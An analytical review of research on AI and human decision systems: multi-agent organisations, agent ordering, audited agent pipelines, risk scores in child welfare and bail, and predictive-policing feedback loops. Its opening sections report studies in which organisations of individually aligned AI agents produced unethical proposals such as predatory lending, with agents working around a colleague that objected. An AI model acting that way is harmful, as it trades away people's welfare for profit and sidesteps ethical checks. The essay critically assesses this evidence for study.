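In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap nearly closed without any change to the organization. In the news task, the new model made single agents and organizations more ethical by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap did not change. A developer who measured only the single agent would have seen an improvement in the news task and might have assumed the problem with teams was gone.

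Where the organizations stopped being less ethical, they also lost nearly all their commercial advantage, which is the reason for using them. An operator might then change the prompts until the advantage returned, and the ethics gap might return too. The averages also hide some bad cases. With Opus 4.5, organizations still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores for a car plant in Detroit and an election campaign. In a separate test of team size, ethics scores on the software tasks still fell as teams grew from one agent to eight.

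OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both on its own and in organizations, so its score had less room to fall. GPT-5-mini's organizations struggled with basic tasks, such as formatting emails correctly. Because nobody had trained these models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues built a second rubric from OpenAI's Model Spec. With it, they found clear gaps in only some scenarios, the largest being 1.4 points on the bank's request. Even that rubric may not match what OpenAI trained the models to do.

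All twelve tasks were designed to set profit or efficiency against ethics, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary team of agents will misbehave. Enforcement actions are also an imperfect guide to serious wrongdoing, because they depend on which cases an agency has the power and staff to pursue. The researchers claim only that there are realistic cases in which a single agent keeps to its specification and an organization of agents running the same model does not, and their results support this.

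### Changing only the order

An organization differs from a single agent in many ways at once, but Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, changed only the order in which four agents acted. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In every order, they reviewed the same 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of a fixed set of names, ages, incomes, credit scores, loan sizes and visa statuses. Each agent saw the application and what the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. In each run, all four used the same model.

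With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4 to 95.4 per cent depending on the order, a spread of 59 points. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the spread across the same 24 orders was 21.7 points according to the full results, though the main text gives 14. With Qwen 2.5 72B, tested in eight orders, it was about 21. Approvals were generally lowest when the risk manager went first. A lender that tested one order would therefore learn little about its approval rate if it deployed another.

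Agents using the larger models also agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected an earlier agent's mistake less than 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas agents using the small model corrected about 20 per cent of mistakes. Four agents who always follow the first add little independent judgement. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people treat their predecessors' agreement as evidence and stop relying on their own evidence.

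Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents assess each application separately, with a fifth as judge. The order then no longer mattered, but the small model's judge approved about 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. Approving almost everyone makes approval rates nearly equal across ethnic groups, so the system would pass a common fairness test but be useless to the lender. The larger Llama model did not have this problem, as its approvals rose from 75 per cent for people with low credit scores to 90 per cent for those with high ones.

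That last result counts against the claim in the paper's title that safety and fairness depend on the pattern of interaction and not on the scale or alignment of the model. Order clearly matters, but a larger model cut its effect by more than half and kept the judge from approving everyone. The order effect is also hard to interpret, because moving an agent changes both who speaks first and who makes the decision. A different approval rate is not in itself unfair, so showing that some orders are less fair would require comparing how each order treats similar applicants from different groups. The models are also small or old by current standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones.

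*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the network determines which kinds of collective behaviour are possible, but not which of them will occur. The study placed 22 models from ten companies in the same discussion networks and found that a measure of how far agents interacted in groups, instead of only in pairs, was practically identical for every model. This result is less surprising than it sounds because the measure describes the network itself, but the paper's claim is sensible.

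### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

If structure can make good agents behave badly, perhaps it can also make unreliable agents produce reliable work. Waites (2026) points out in *Artificial Organisations* that human institutions have always worked on this assumption. Companies have auditors and journals have peer reviewers because nobody expects every accountant or author to be honest and careful.

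Waites built a document-writing system with three main agents. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 on whether it meets the brief and makes sense to a reader. The software gives the Critic no way to open the sources, so keeping them hidden doesn't depend on the Critic following instructions. They are hidden because an evaluator who knows that evidence exists may forgive a draft for failing to explain it. The Composer keeps revising until the score reaches a threshold, typically 85.

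The system completed 69 per cent of 474 projects. The Corroborator flagged 52 per cent of the 733 drafts it reviewed as containing at least one fabricated claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79 per cent, between the first and last drafts, and projects took an average of 4.3 rounds. A completed project cost 29 cents.

In one case, Waites asked for a literature review but supplied only the transcript of a search, with titles, names and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer then asked for clarification, and next produced a plain list of references, which the Critic scored at 28. In the fourth round, although nobody had told it to refuse, the Composer declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response at 85.

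These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the structure made the work reliable. There was no control group, so a single agent that revised its own draft four times might have done as well. The 79 per cent improvement is in scores from the system's own Critic, and a process that continues until the Critic is satisfied will usually end with a higher score. Waites argues that the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts shows real quality control, but a Corroborator that accepted half the drafts at random would produce the same split. An independent reader would have to check a sample of its verdicts to tell the difference. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under close human direction and after reading theories of institutional design. Waites acknowledges these limits and presents the work as a reason to run controlled experiments.

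As in the opening example, the value of a second checker depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of fabricated claims. If their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same claims, 20 per cent do and the second reviewer adds nothing. All the agents in Waites's system used models from the Claude 4.5 family, so their mistakes may well overlap. Giving the Corroborator and the Critic different information should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

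Still, one difference between Waites's system and Shen's consultancy may explain why one study reports better behaviour and the other worse. Both divide the work and restrict what each agent has to think about, but in Waites's system one agent's job is to find fabrication, and a draft can't proceed without its approval. In the consultancy, no agent had to approve the ethics of the proposal, and colleagues could work around anyone who objected. A judge who can refuse a placement has the same kind of power as Waites's agent, whereas a caseworker who can only email their concerns does not.

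### Telling a weak component from a faulty structure

The fairness theorems and agent experiments show that aligned parts can make a misaligned whole, but not that they always do. Fair rules stay fair when combined under known conditions, and the ethics gap almost vanished in two of three settings.

When a test of the whole system goes badly, the operator needs to know what to repair. A suitable experiment would keep the cases, tools and computing budget the same and vary the model and the structure separately. For the bank's request, it could compare:

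- each agent working alone, with its usual role but the client's whole request;
- the consultancy as Shen and colleagues built it;
- the same consultancy, with the ethical constraints written into every sub-task;
- the same consultancy, with one agent able to block the final proposal.

The researchers would run each version many times with an older and a newer model. Raters would then score the proposals without knowing which version they were reading.

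If an agent recommends predatory loans when it works alone with all the facts, it is a weak component, and a better model should help in every version. If every agent behaves well alone but the consultancy does not, and the same agents succeed once one of them can block the proposal, the problem is the structure. A new model might also help in some versions but not others, as it did across Shen's tasks. The operator would then have to test the combination of model and structure it meant to use, and retest it after changing either one.

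Parts of this design already exist. Bajaj and colleagues varied order and model together, but mostly measured approvals rather than adherence to a stated value. Waites proposes comparing his system with a single agent and with a version that merely instructs the Critic not to look at the sources. Both would help show which kind of repair works, though neither would settle which agent was to blame for a particular failure.

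The experiment is harder at the hotline because people can override the score and nobody can rerun a family's case. The county could still try part of it on old reports by giving supervisors the same files and showing them the score either before or after they form a view.

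## What happens when people act on a model's advice

A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline who reads a score of 16 has to turn a model's prediction into a decision. The RAND paper's first question is about the decision transition cost, which is whatever is lost in that step. Chouldechova and colleagues reported frequent overrides at the hotline in 2018, and those overrides are the obvious place to look for this loss.

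The number of times supervisors override a model's scores doesn't show how often they prevent its mistakes or pass them on. To measure that, researchers also need to know whether the scores were right, or what later happened to the people concerned.

### Four causes and the traces they leave

Each of the four causes that the RAND paper names should leave a different pattern in an agency's records.

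- Distrust concerns a particular model, so overrides should rise after staff see it make an obvious mistake and fall once developers have fixed it.
- Cultural aversion is an objection to any model advising on such decisions. Overrides should be common from the first day, however accurate the model is, and should vary between offices that use the same one.
- Under professional discretion, overrides should cluster where staff know something the model doesn't, or where the law matters more than the risk.
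- If the trouble is that nobody can explain the model, staff cannot tell good scores from bad ones. They should override both about equally often, and do better once someone explains the scores.

In practice, causes such as distrust and opacity mix. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites interviews in which the hotline's screeners said they had learned little about how the tool worked. They thought it unreliable because it behaved in ways they didn't expect, and they made a game of working out what drove the scores.

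All four causes lead people to use advice too little, but people can also rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a danger because the software did not flag it, or act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Algorithms can also create extra work that doesn't show up in people's decisions, so a log of overrides would not record it. During two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency, Saxena and Guha watched caseworkers repair procedures that algorithms had disrupted.

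### When the hotline showed the wrong score

A software fault at the hotline created a natural test of whether staff can recognise bad advice. After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores based on false information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Most were correct or close, but some were far off. The study covers 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had a choice.

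Staff opened an investigation 66 per cent of the time when the software marked a report as requiring one, and 57 per cent of the time when that mark was a mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken marks, so the rate for correct marks must have been somewhat higher.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the county later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

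This pattern fits professional discretion better than the other causes. Staff who could not judge the scores would have treated correct and incorrect ones alike. If staff had rejected the tool on principle, its launch would have changed little, but the investigation rate for families above the mandatory threshold rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the launch, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

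But the errors this fault produced were unusually easy to detect, because the correct records were still in the county's system, where staff could read them. The study does not show that staff would notice a score the tool calculated correctly from misleading records, such as those of a family that pays for private care. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and that people hired later may not have the same skill.

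Staff did not catch every mistaken mark, and they investigated more than half of the families who had one. Researchers cannot reproduce the fault on earlier reports, so nobody knows how many of these families staff would have investigated without the mark.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool's arrival had little effect on the size of racial gaps in investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined what the gap would have been if the county had followed the tool automatically. It used records of 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and mid-2018, excluding reports on which staff had no choice.

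| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Automatic decisions would thus have more than doubled the gap. That is a strong argument against removing the staff, but it doesn't show that the tool made their decisions fairer, because the gap was almost the same before they started using it.

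The hypothetical rule would also investigate more families of both races than the staff do, because it investigates every child whom the tool labels high risk, which is 58 per cent of all children. A rule with a higher threshold might produce a smaller gap. Equal investigation rates would not by themselves be fair if more children in one group were in danger, and these figures cannot show whether that is the case.

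This analysis corrects the original paper. Stapleton and colleagues reran everything after the county supplied better data and advised different exclusions. The racial gaps barely changed, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool alone had appeared more accurate than staff using it (51.0 versus 46.5 per cent), but in the rerun it appeared less accurate (48.4 versus 50.4 per cent). They concluded that the data were not enough to determine which was more accurate. They also doubt that accuracy on the tool's own targets is a fair test of the staff, who are not trying to predict placement.

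### A randomised trial in Colorado

Researchers who compare outcomes before and after a tool is introduced can mistake other changes for its effects. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this by randomising access to a similar score in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Each report went to a team of about five social workers, who discussed it and had to agree on whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. Teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

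Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. Their index combines six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies that better care might have prevented, and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care scored 0.46 higher than those who did not. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

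Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Someone who measured only whether teams followed the score would have concluded that it had no effect. Caseworkers found injuries on 6 per cent of the children they investigated without the score and about 11 per cent with it. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards when teams had the score, though this difference was only weakly significant.

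The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When teams could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that distinguished new concerns from old ones. The score summarised the family's history, which may have given the teams more time to consider what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty. But the notes cannot show whether the number itself helped or whether seeing any score reminded people to think about the family's past.

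The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. A simpler count of the relevant visits fell by 13 per cent, with a p-value of 0.100. The trial detected no effect on removals or on new reports to the hotline, though it was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

### Do Colorado and Allegheny disagree?

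The Colorado trial also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, while teams with it investigated the two groups at comparable rates. This seems to contradict the finding from Allegheny that the tool would have widened the gap if staff had not limited its influence.

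Stapleton and colleagues mainly compare staff who have a tool with the tool alone, whereas the Colorado trial compares staff who have a tool with staff who don't. Both results can be true if people and models make different mistakes and each corrects some of the other's.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. They kept the share of children investigated at 30 per cent, which removes the difference in severity that complicates the Allegheny comparison. Following the score alone would have sent caseworkers to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without it did. Consistent with the Allegheny results, gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when teams used the score than they would have been under the score alone, although some of these estimates were imprecise.

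They may differ in how the tool affects the staff's own gap. In Allegheny the gap fell by less than one point after the launch, while in Colorado it fell a great deal among low-scoring children. Differences between the tools could explain this. The Allegheny tool uses records such as jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care, while most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from families' earlier contact with child protection. Colorado also had teams make the decisions, and teams might be more willing to question a colleague's first impression.

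Chance is a simpler explanation. The Colorado sample had only 170 black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so one child could change a group's rate by more than four percentage points. Grimon and Mills are careful about this finding, and they withdrew an earlier claim that the score significantly reduced disparities in harm after discovering that statistical software had mishandled the test. The estimates still suggest that those disparities roughly halved, but they are also consistent with no change.

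### A judge with and without a score

Child-protection workers piece together hundreds of facts about a family. A judge setting bail has less to read, so a score might add less. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial there that randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment. Their interim data covered 1,891 first arrests.

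A bail decision can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers cannot count false positives directly, because they cannot observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

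Randomisation solves it for the comparison between the judge with the score and the judge without it. Imagine 100 arrests in each group, with 70 people in each who would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers never learn the number 70, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 50 of these people without the score and 53 with it, false positives must have fallen by three. The answer is three whatever the hidden number is:

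FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

Here FP is the share of false positives and TN is the share of people whom the judge correctly releases on a signature bond.

Evaluating the score alone is harder, because judges set bail for every group in the trial. When the judge and the score agree, they make the same mistakes, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the judge releases someone against the recommendation, that person's behaviour shows which was right. This happened in 20.7 per cent of the cases in which the judge saw no score. In another 9.4 per cent, the judge demanded cash bail where the tool would have recommended release, so no one knows how the person would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results those cases could produce and report the range between them.

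Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Always following the recommendation would have led to more false positives and, for violent crime, more mistakes overall. When the researchers gave Llama3, an open language model, the same information and asked it to choose, it was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes.

Which decision-maker is better also depends on how much each mistake matters. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge over the score only if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours the judge even if needless cash bail is considered only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. The evidence did not favour the score alone at any weighting the researchers tried.

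These results come from part of the trial's data and, as Grimon and Mills note, from a single judge. They also concern one simple tool based on nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss a more sophisticated model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In simulations based on real bail decisions, this model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These reductions depend on judges following the model's recommendations, which the trial shows they may not do.

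### Agreement is a poor measure of influence

The Dane County judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the cases where it was available. That figure alone overstates the recommendation's influence, because the judge's decisions also matched it in 69.9 per cent of the cases where the judge did not see it. Showing the score changed agreement by less than six percentage points.

A newer trial in four Utah counties had a similar result in very different circumstances. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from written files without a hearing. Here the judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7 per cent of all cases where they could not see its recommendation, they demanded cash bail although the tool had recommended release. This fell to 46.1 per cent where they could see it. Overall agreement between the judges and the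 tool rose from about 42 to 48 per cent.

Judges in both states moved about six points towards the recommendation, which made the Utah judges more lenient. This movement did not reduce mistakes in Dane County, while decisions in Colorado improved without moving towards the score. Colorado had the worse problem if transition costs mean a failure to follow the model, but it did better if they mean a failure to turn the model's information into better decisions, which is the meaning that matters to the families.

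### High risk is not a reason to intervene

A good decision may also depart from an accurate risk score because, as Imai and colleagues point out, the score predicts what will happen if officials do nothing, not what will happen if they act.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of arrest for a new crime if the judge releases them. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10 per cent but raise the second's to 35 per cent, perhaps because he would lose his job while in jail. Both get the same risk score, but cash bail makes sense only for the first.

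Imai and colleagues divide people into four types. Some will stay out of trouble and some will reoffend whatever the judge does. The other two types are "preventable" cases, where cash bail stops a crime, and "backlash" cases, where it causes one. Their proposed "triage score" would account for all four types and the value people place on each result, including regret at jailing someone needlessly. The paper offers a framework for such scores but does not build one for courts to use.

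Nobody can observe which type a person is, because the judge makes only one decision. To estimate how common the types are and what effects the decisions have, researchers need to know what influenced the judge. Utah is a good place to try this because all of that was in the files, including the police account of the arrest. At the Allegheny hotline, a supervisor may also hear about the caller's tone from the screener, and that might never be recorded.

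The same distinction may explain why the Colorado teams did not pursue high-scoring cases. Of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. The trial also suggests that forcing teams to visit such families would have helped little. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above average when they could. A mandatory rule like Allegheny's might have improved decisions made without the score, but teams that could see it had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

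### How typical these results are

Most research finds smaller effects than Colorado's. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases. A meta-analysis of 22 field studies found less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find little sign that judges defer to the tools too readily. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

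A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations tended to do well when people were better at the task than the AI, and badly when the AI was better.

This is a harder test than the one most agencies care about. A county that cannot legally let software decide wants to know whether its staff do better with advice than without it, and they can do so while still doing worse than the software alone. Colorado's teams did better with advice. Grimon and Mills also claim that the teams beat the score alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Under assumptions that favoured the score, the teams still did slightly better on harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

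The meta-analysis fits the Colorado result in one respect. The teams had information that the model lacked, above all what the caller had just said, and they knew the model lacked it. Grimon and Mills think this helped the teams judge when to rely on the score, and suggest that giving a model more data does not always help when people make the final decision.

The experiments in the meta-analysis end in June 2023, so they provide little evidence about working with current language models. The Llama3 comparison in Dane County is later, but the judge never saw Llama3's advice. Language models could change the problem because they can give reasons as well as a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that adding explanations to the hotline's score might have helped staff notice the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the explanation and stop checking the records. A trial of language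 models would therefore need some cases that pair wrong advice with a plausible justification, to test whether people still catch the errors.

### Telling a good override from a bad one

Overriding a model's advice protects a value when the person acts on something relevant that the model doesn't account for, or serves a legitimate aim that the model leaves out. It defeats a value when the person acts on something irrelevant or applies a good reason unequally.

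When judges override an algorithm, they sometimes improve on its decisions and sometimes make them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, though such an address was not a particularly good sign of misconduct. In Virginia, judges who departed from the sentencing tool were more lenient towards some defendants because of their age or employment, but gave black defendants longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

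At the hotline, a supervisor might close a report with a score of 19 because a caseworker visited last month and the caller is repeating the same complaint. Another supervisor might close a similar report because the parents sounded respectable on an earlier call. Both decisions add one to the override count, even though the first spares a family a pointless visit and the second may leave a child in danger.

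The county already documents and reviews overrides of mandatory investigations. To distinguish these cases it would need to record four things:

- the supervisor's view before seeing the score, which shows whether the score changed anything;
- the reason for the decision, written before anyone knows the outcome;
- the information available at the time, so that a reviewer can check whether the reason was true and whether the model already took it into account;
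- what later happened to the child, including when the county closed the report.

The last is the hardest because nobody visits some of the homes. Using hospital injury records, as in the Colorado trial, is better than sending caseworkers to a random sample of those homes, because hospitals record injuries whether or not a caseworker has visited. The records are incomplete, since neglect often leaves no injury and some families avoid hospitals, but they don't depend on the county's decisions about whom to investigate.

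If reports were assigned to supervisors roughly at random, the county could compare supervisors who often override high scores with those who rarely do. Suppose the first group closes many more high-scoring reports, but the children in all the reports it handles suffer no more injuries. Its overrides would then be sparing families further intervention without visible harm to children. More injuries would suggest that the group was missing children who needed help. The county should also check whether supervisors accept the same reason for an override equally often for black and white families, because overrides that look harmless on average could still be unfair.

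Even complete records would not always show whether overrides protected the county's values or defeated them. Suppose overrides reduced needless investigations of poor families but allowed a few more injuries. The records would show the size of each effect, but the answer would still depend on how the county had decided to weigh the two effects.

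## Measuring and monitoring a system over time

Override records describe how the hotline worked during one period. A year later, supervisors may trust the score more, new staff may read case files less carefully, and the model may be using records that its own earlier scores helped create. The RAND paper's second question is how to predict such changes when people and software keep adjusting to each other.

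The best-understood example is much simpler than a county agency. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to an urn of coloured balls, a model simple enough to give exact results.

### Patrols and the urn

Imagine a city with two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every morning, software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A the next day.

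Suppose crime is equal in the two neighbourhoods, the officer discovers one crime on every visit, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. On the first day the officer is equally likely to go to either neighbourhood. If he goes to A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the chance that he visits A on the second day is 67 per cent. A second visit to A raises the chance to 75 per cent, and a third raises it to 80 per cent. The software then attributes 80 per cent of the city's crime to A, although A has only half.

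Half of all such cities would have a four-to-one split after three days, because the chance of three visits in a row to A is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼, and the chance for B is the same.

More data won't correct the error. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, and that the odds of each level depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it starts with one of each, every level from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more heavily, the share will probably settle between 50 and 70 per cent, so the old imbalance lasts even though crime is equal in both areas.

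Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. Suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance, so B has 52.4 per cent of the crime (11 out of 21). If 80 per cent of visits are to B, the expected number of discoveries per day is 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 in B and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 in A, so 81.5 per cent of the new records come from B.

| Visits to B | New records from B | New records from B after the correction described below |
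|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Without the correction, B's share of new records is always higher on average than its share of visits, so its share of visits keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 per cent, so a difference of one percentage point eventually leaves A with almost no patrols.

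Residents also report crimes, including in places the officer didn't visit, which limits the damage. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The area with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that police discovered, it ended up sending every patrol there. Giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, with a final share of about 60 per cent according to their formula. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in each area, and the paper cites considerable evidence that they don't.

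### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose that when the officer discovers a crime, the software should draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball differs in colour from the first. If 80 per cent of the balls are black, the software discards 80 per cent of discoveries in B and 20 per cent of those in A. Expected new records per day are then 0.088 × 0.2 = 0.0176 for B and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for A, which gives B its correct share of 52.4 per cent. Crimes that residents report don't need this filter, so the software should count them all.

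A police department could filter the data without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried this on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter but fluctuated around the correct value with it, though the forecasts were still noisy.

The filter works only if every neighbourhood has some chance of being patrolled. If commanders send all patrols to the area with the highest forecast, police discover nothing elsewhere, and reweighting can't make up for the missing records. The city would have to send some patrols at random. The filter also can't help if officers record minor offences more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, because it assumes that discoveries reflect true crime rates.

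The hotline's records also feed into its later scores, but supervisors don't choose which families to investigate at random. The county doesn't know how likely each family was to be investigated, so it can't simply use the filter's approach.

### What an audit would miss

An auditor who tested the policing model at launch, when police split their visits equally between the two neighbourhoods, would find that the new records matched the true crime rates almost perfectly. A later auditor who compared forecasts with police records might also find no fault, because police find most crime where the model sends them.

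Tracking patrols over time would reveal the drift towards B but not the other error, in which patrols settle at an unequal split between two equal neighbourhoods and stay there. An auditor needs a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

The evidence for these loops comes mostly from theory and simulation, and the Oakland exercise used estimated crime rates. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when police followed an algorithm's map with days when they followed an analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This is somewhat reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show whether patrols drift over several years. The algorithm also forecast burglary and car theft, which victims often report, so under the urn model the loop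 should be weaker than for drug crime. A better test would track each area's share of patrols for years and compare it with surveys of victims.

### Simulating people who adapt

The urn model leaves out most of what makes a system adaptive. In the model, burglars don't move when patrols arrive, residents don't stop calling the police, and commanders never overrule the software. Simulations with artificial people could include such reactions, but someone would have to check that the artificial people behave like real ones.

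Language models have made such checks easier to attempt. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model reproduced participants' answers to a major social survey 85 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

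That is impressive for individuals answering questions, but it is little evidence of how a group of them would change one another's behaviour at work. For a harder test, researchers could simulate the hotline's supervisors using only data from before the tool's launch, then check whether the simulation predicts what happened next. After the launch, investigations of families above the mandatory threshold rose, while the overall rate barely changed. If a simulation predicted both results, the county could place some trust in it when considering a new display or threshold. The researchers would need to make sure the language model had not been trained on the published results.

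### Scoring a set of rules

Anyone who uses a simulation to choose between two sets of rules needs to measure how well each set serves a value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use functions for this purpose but rarely define them mathematically. One exception is *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021).

In their model, the world is always in some state, and actions move it to another. A norm changes where actions lead, as an income tax changes how much a salary adds to someone's savings. For any two states, a function gives the extent to which a person prefers the second to the first with respect to some value, from −1 to 1. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference change per step:

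Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prfᵥ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) / Σₚ length(p)

Here p is a possible path under the norm, sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ are the states before and after its i-th step, and Prfᵥ is the preference function.

Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gets nothing. One way to measure inequality is to divide the gap between their totals by the larger total. Suppose both start with nothing, which counts as equal, and both cooperate in the first round. In the second round, only the second player defects.

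| Norm | Totals after round 1 | Totals after round 2 | Final inequality | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Tax of one-third | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Tax of 3 on a gain of 6, and 5 on a gain of 9 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The last column is the change in inequality divided by two, the number of steps. The graduated tax does best by a small margin. In Sierra and colleagues' simulations, which sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, it also came first for this version of equality whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random.

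But this tax leaves both players poorer than no tax would. The poorer player ends with 3 instead of 6, and nobody receives the revenue. The score improves because the rules destroy wealth, which is probably not what most people want from equality.

The ranking also depends on how people define the value. Sierra and colleagues try four preference functions for equality, one of which counts only the first player's gain. If that player always cooperates and the other chooses at random, this function ranks no tax first and the graduated tax last. The function hardly seems to measure equality, but it can still be used in the formula.

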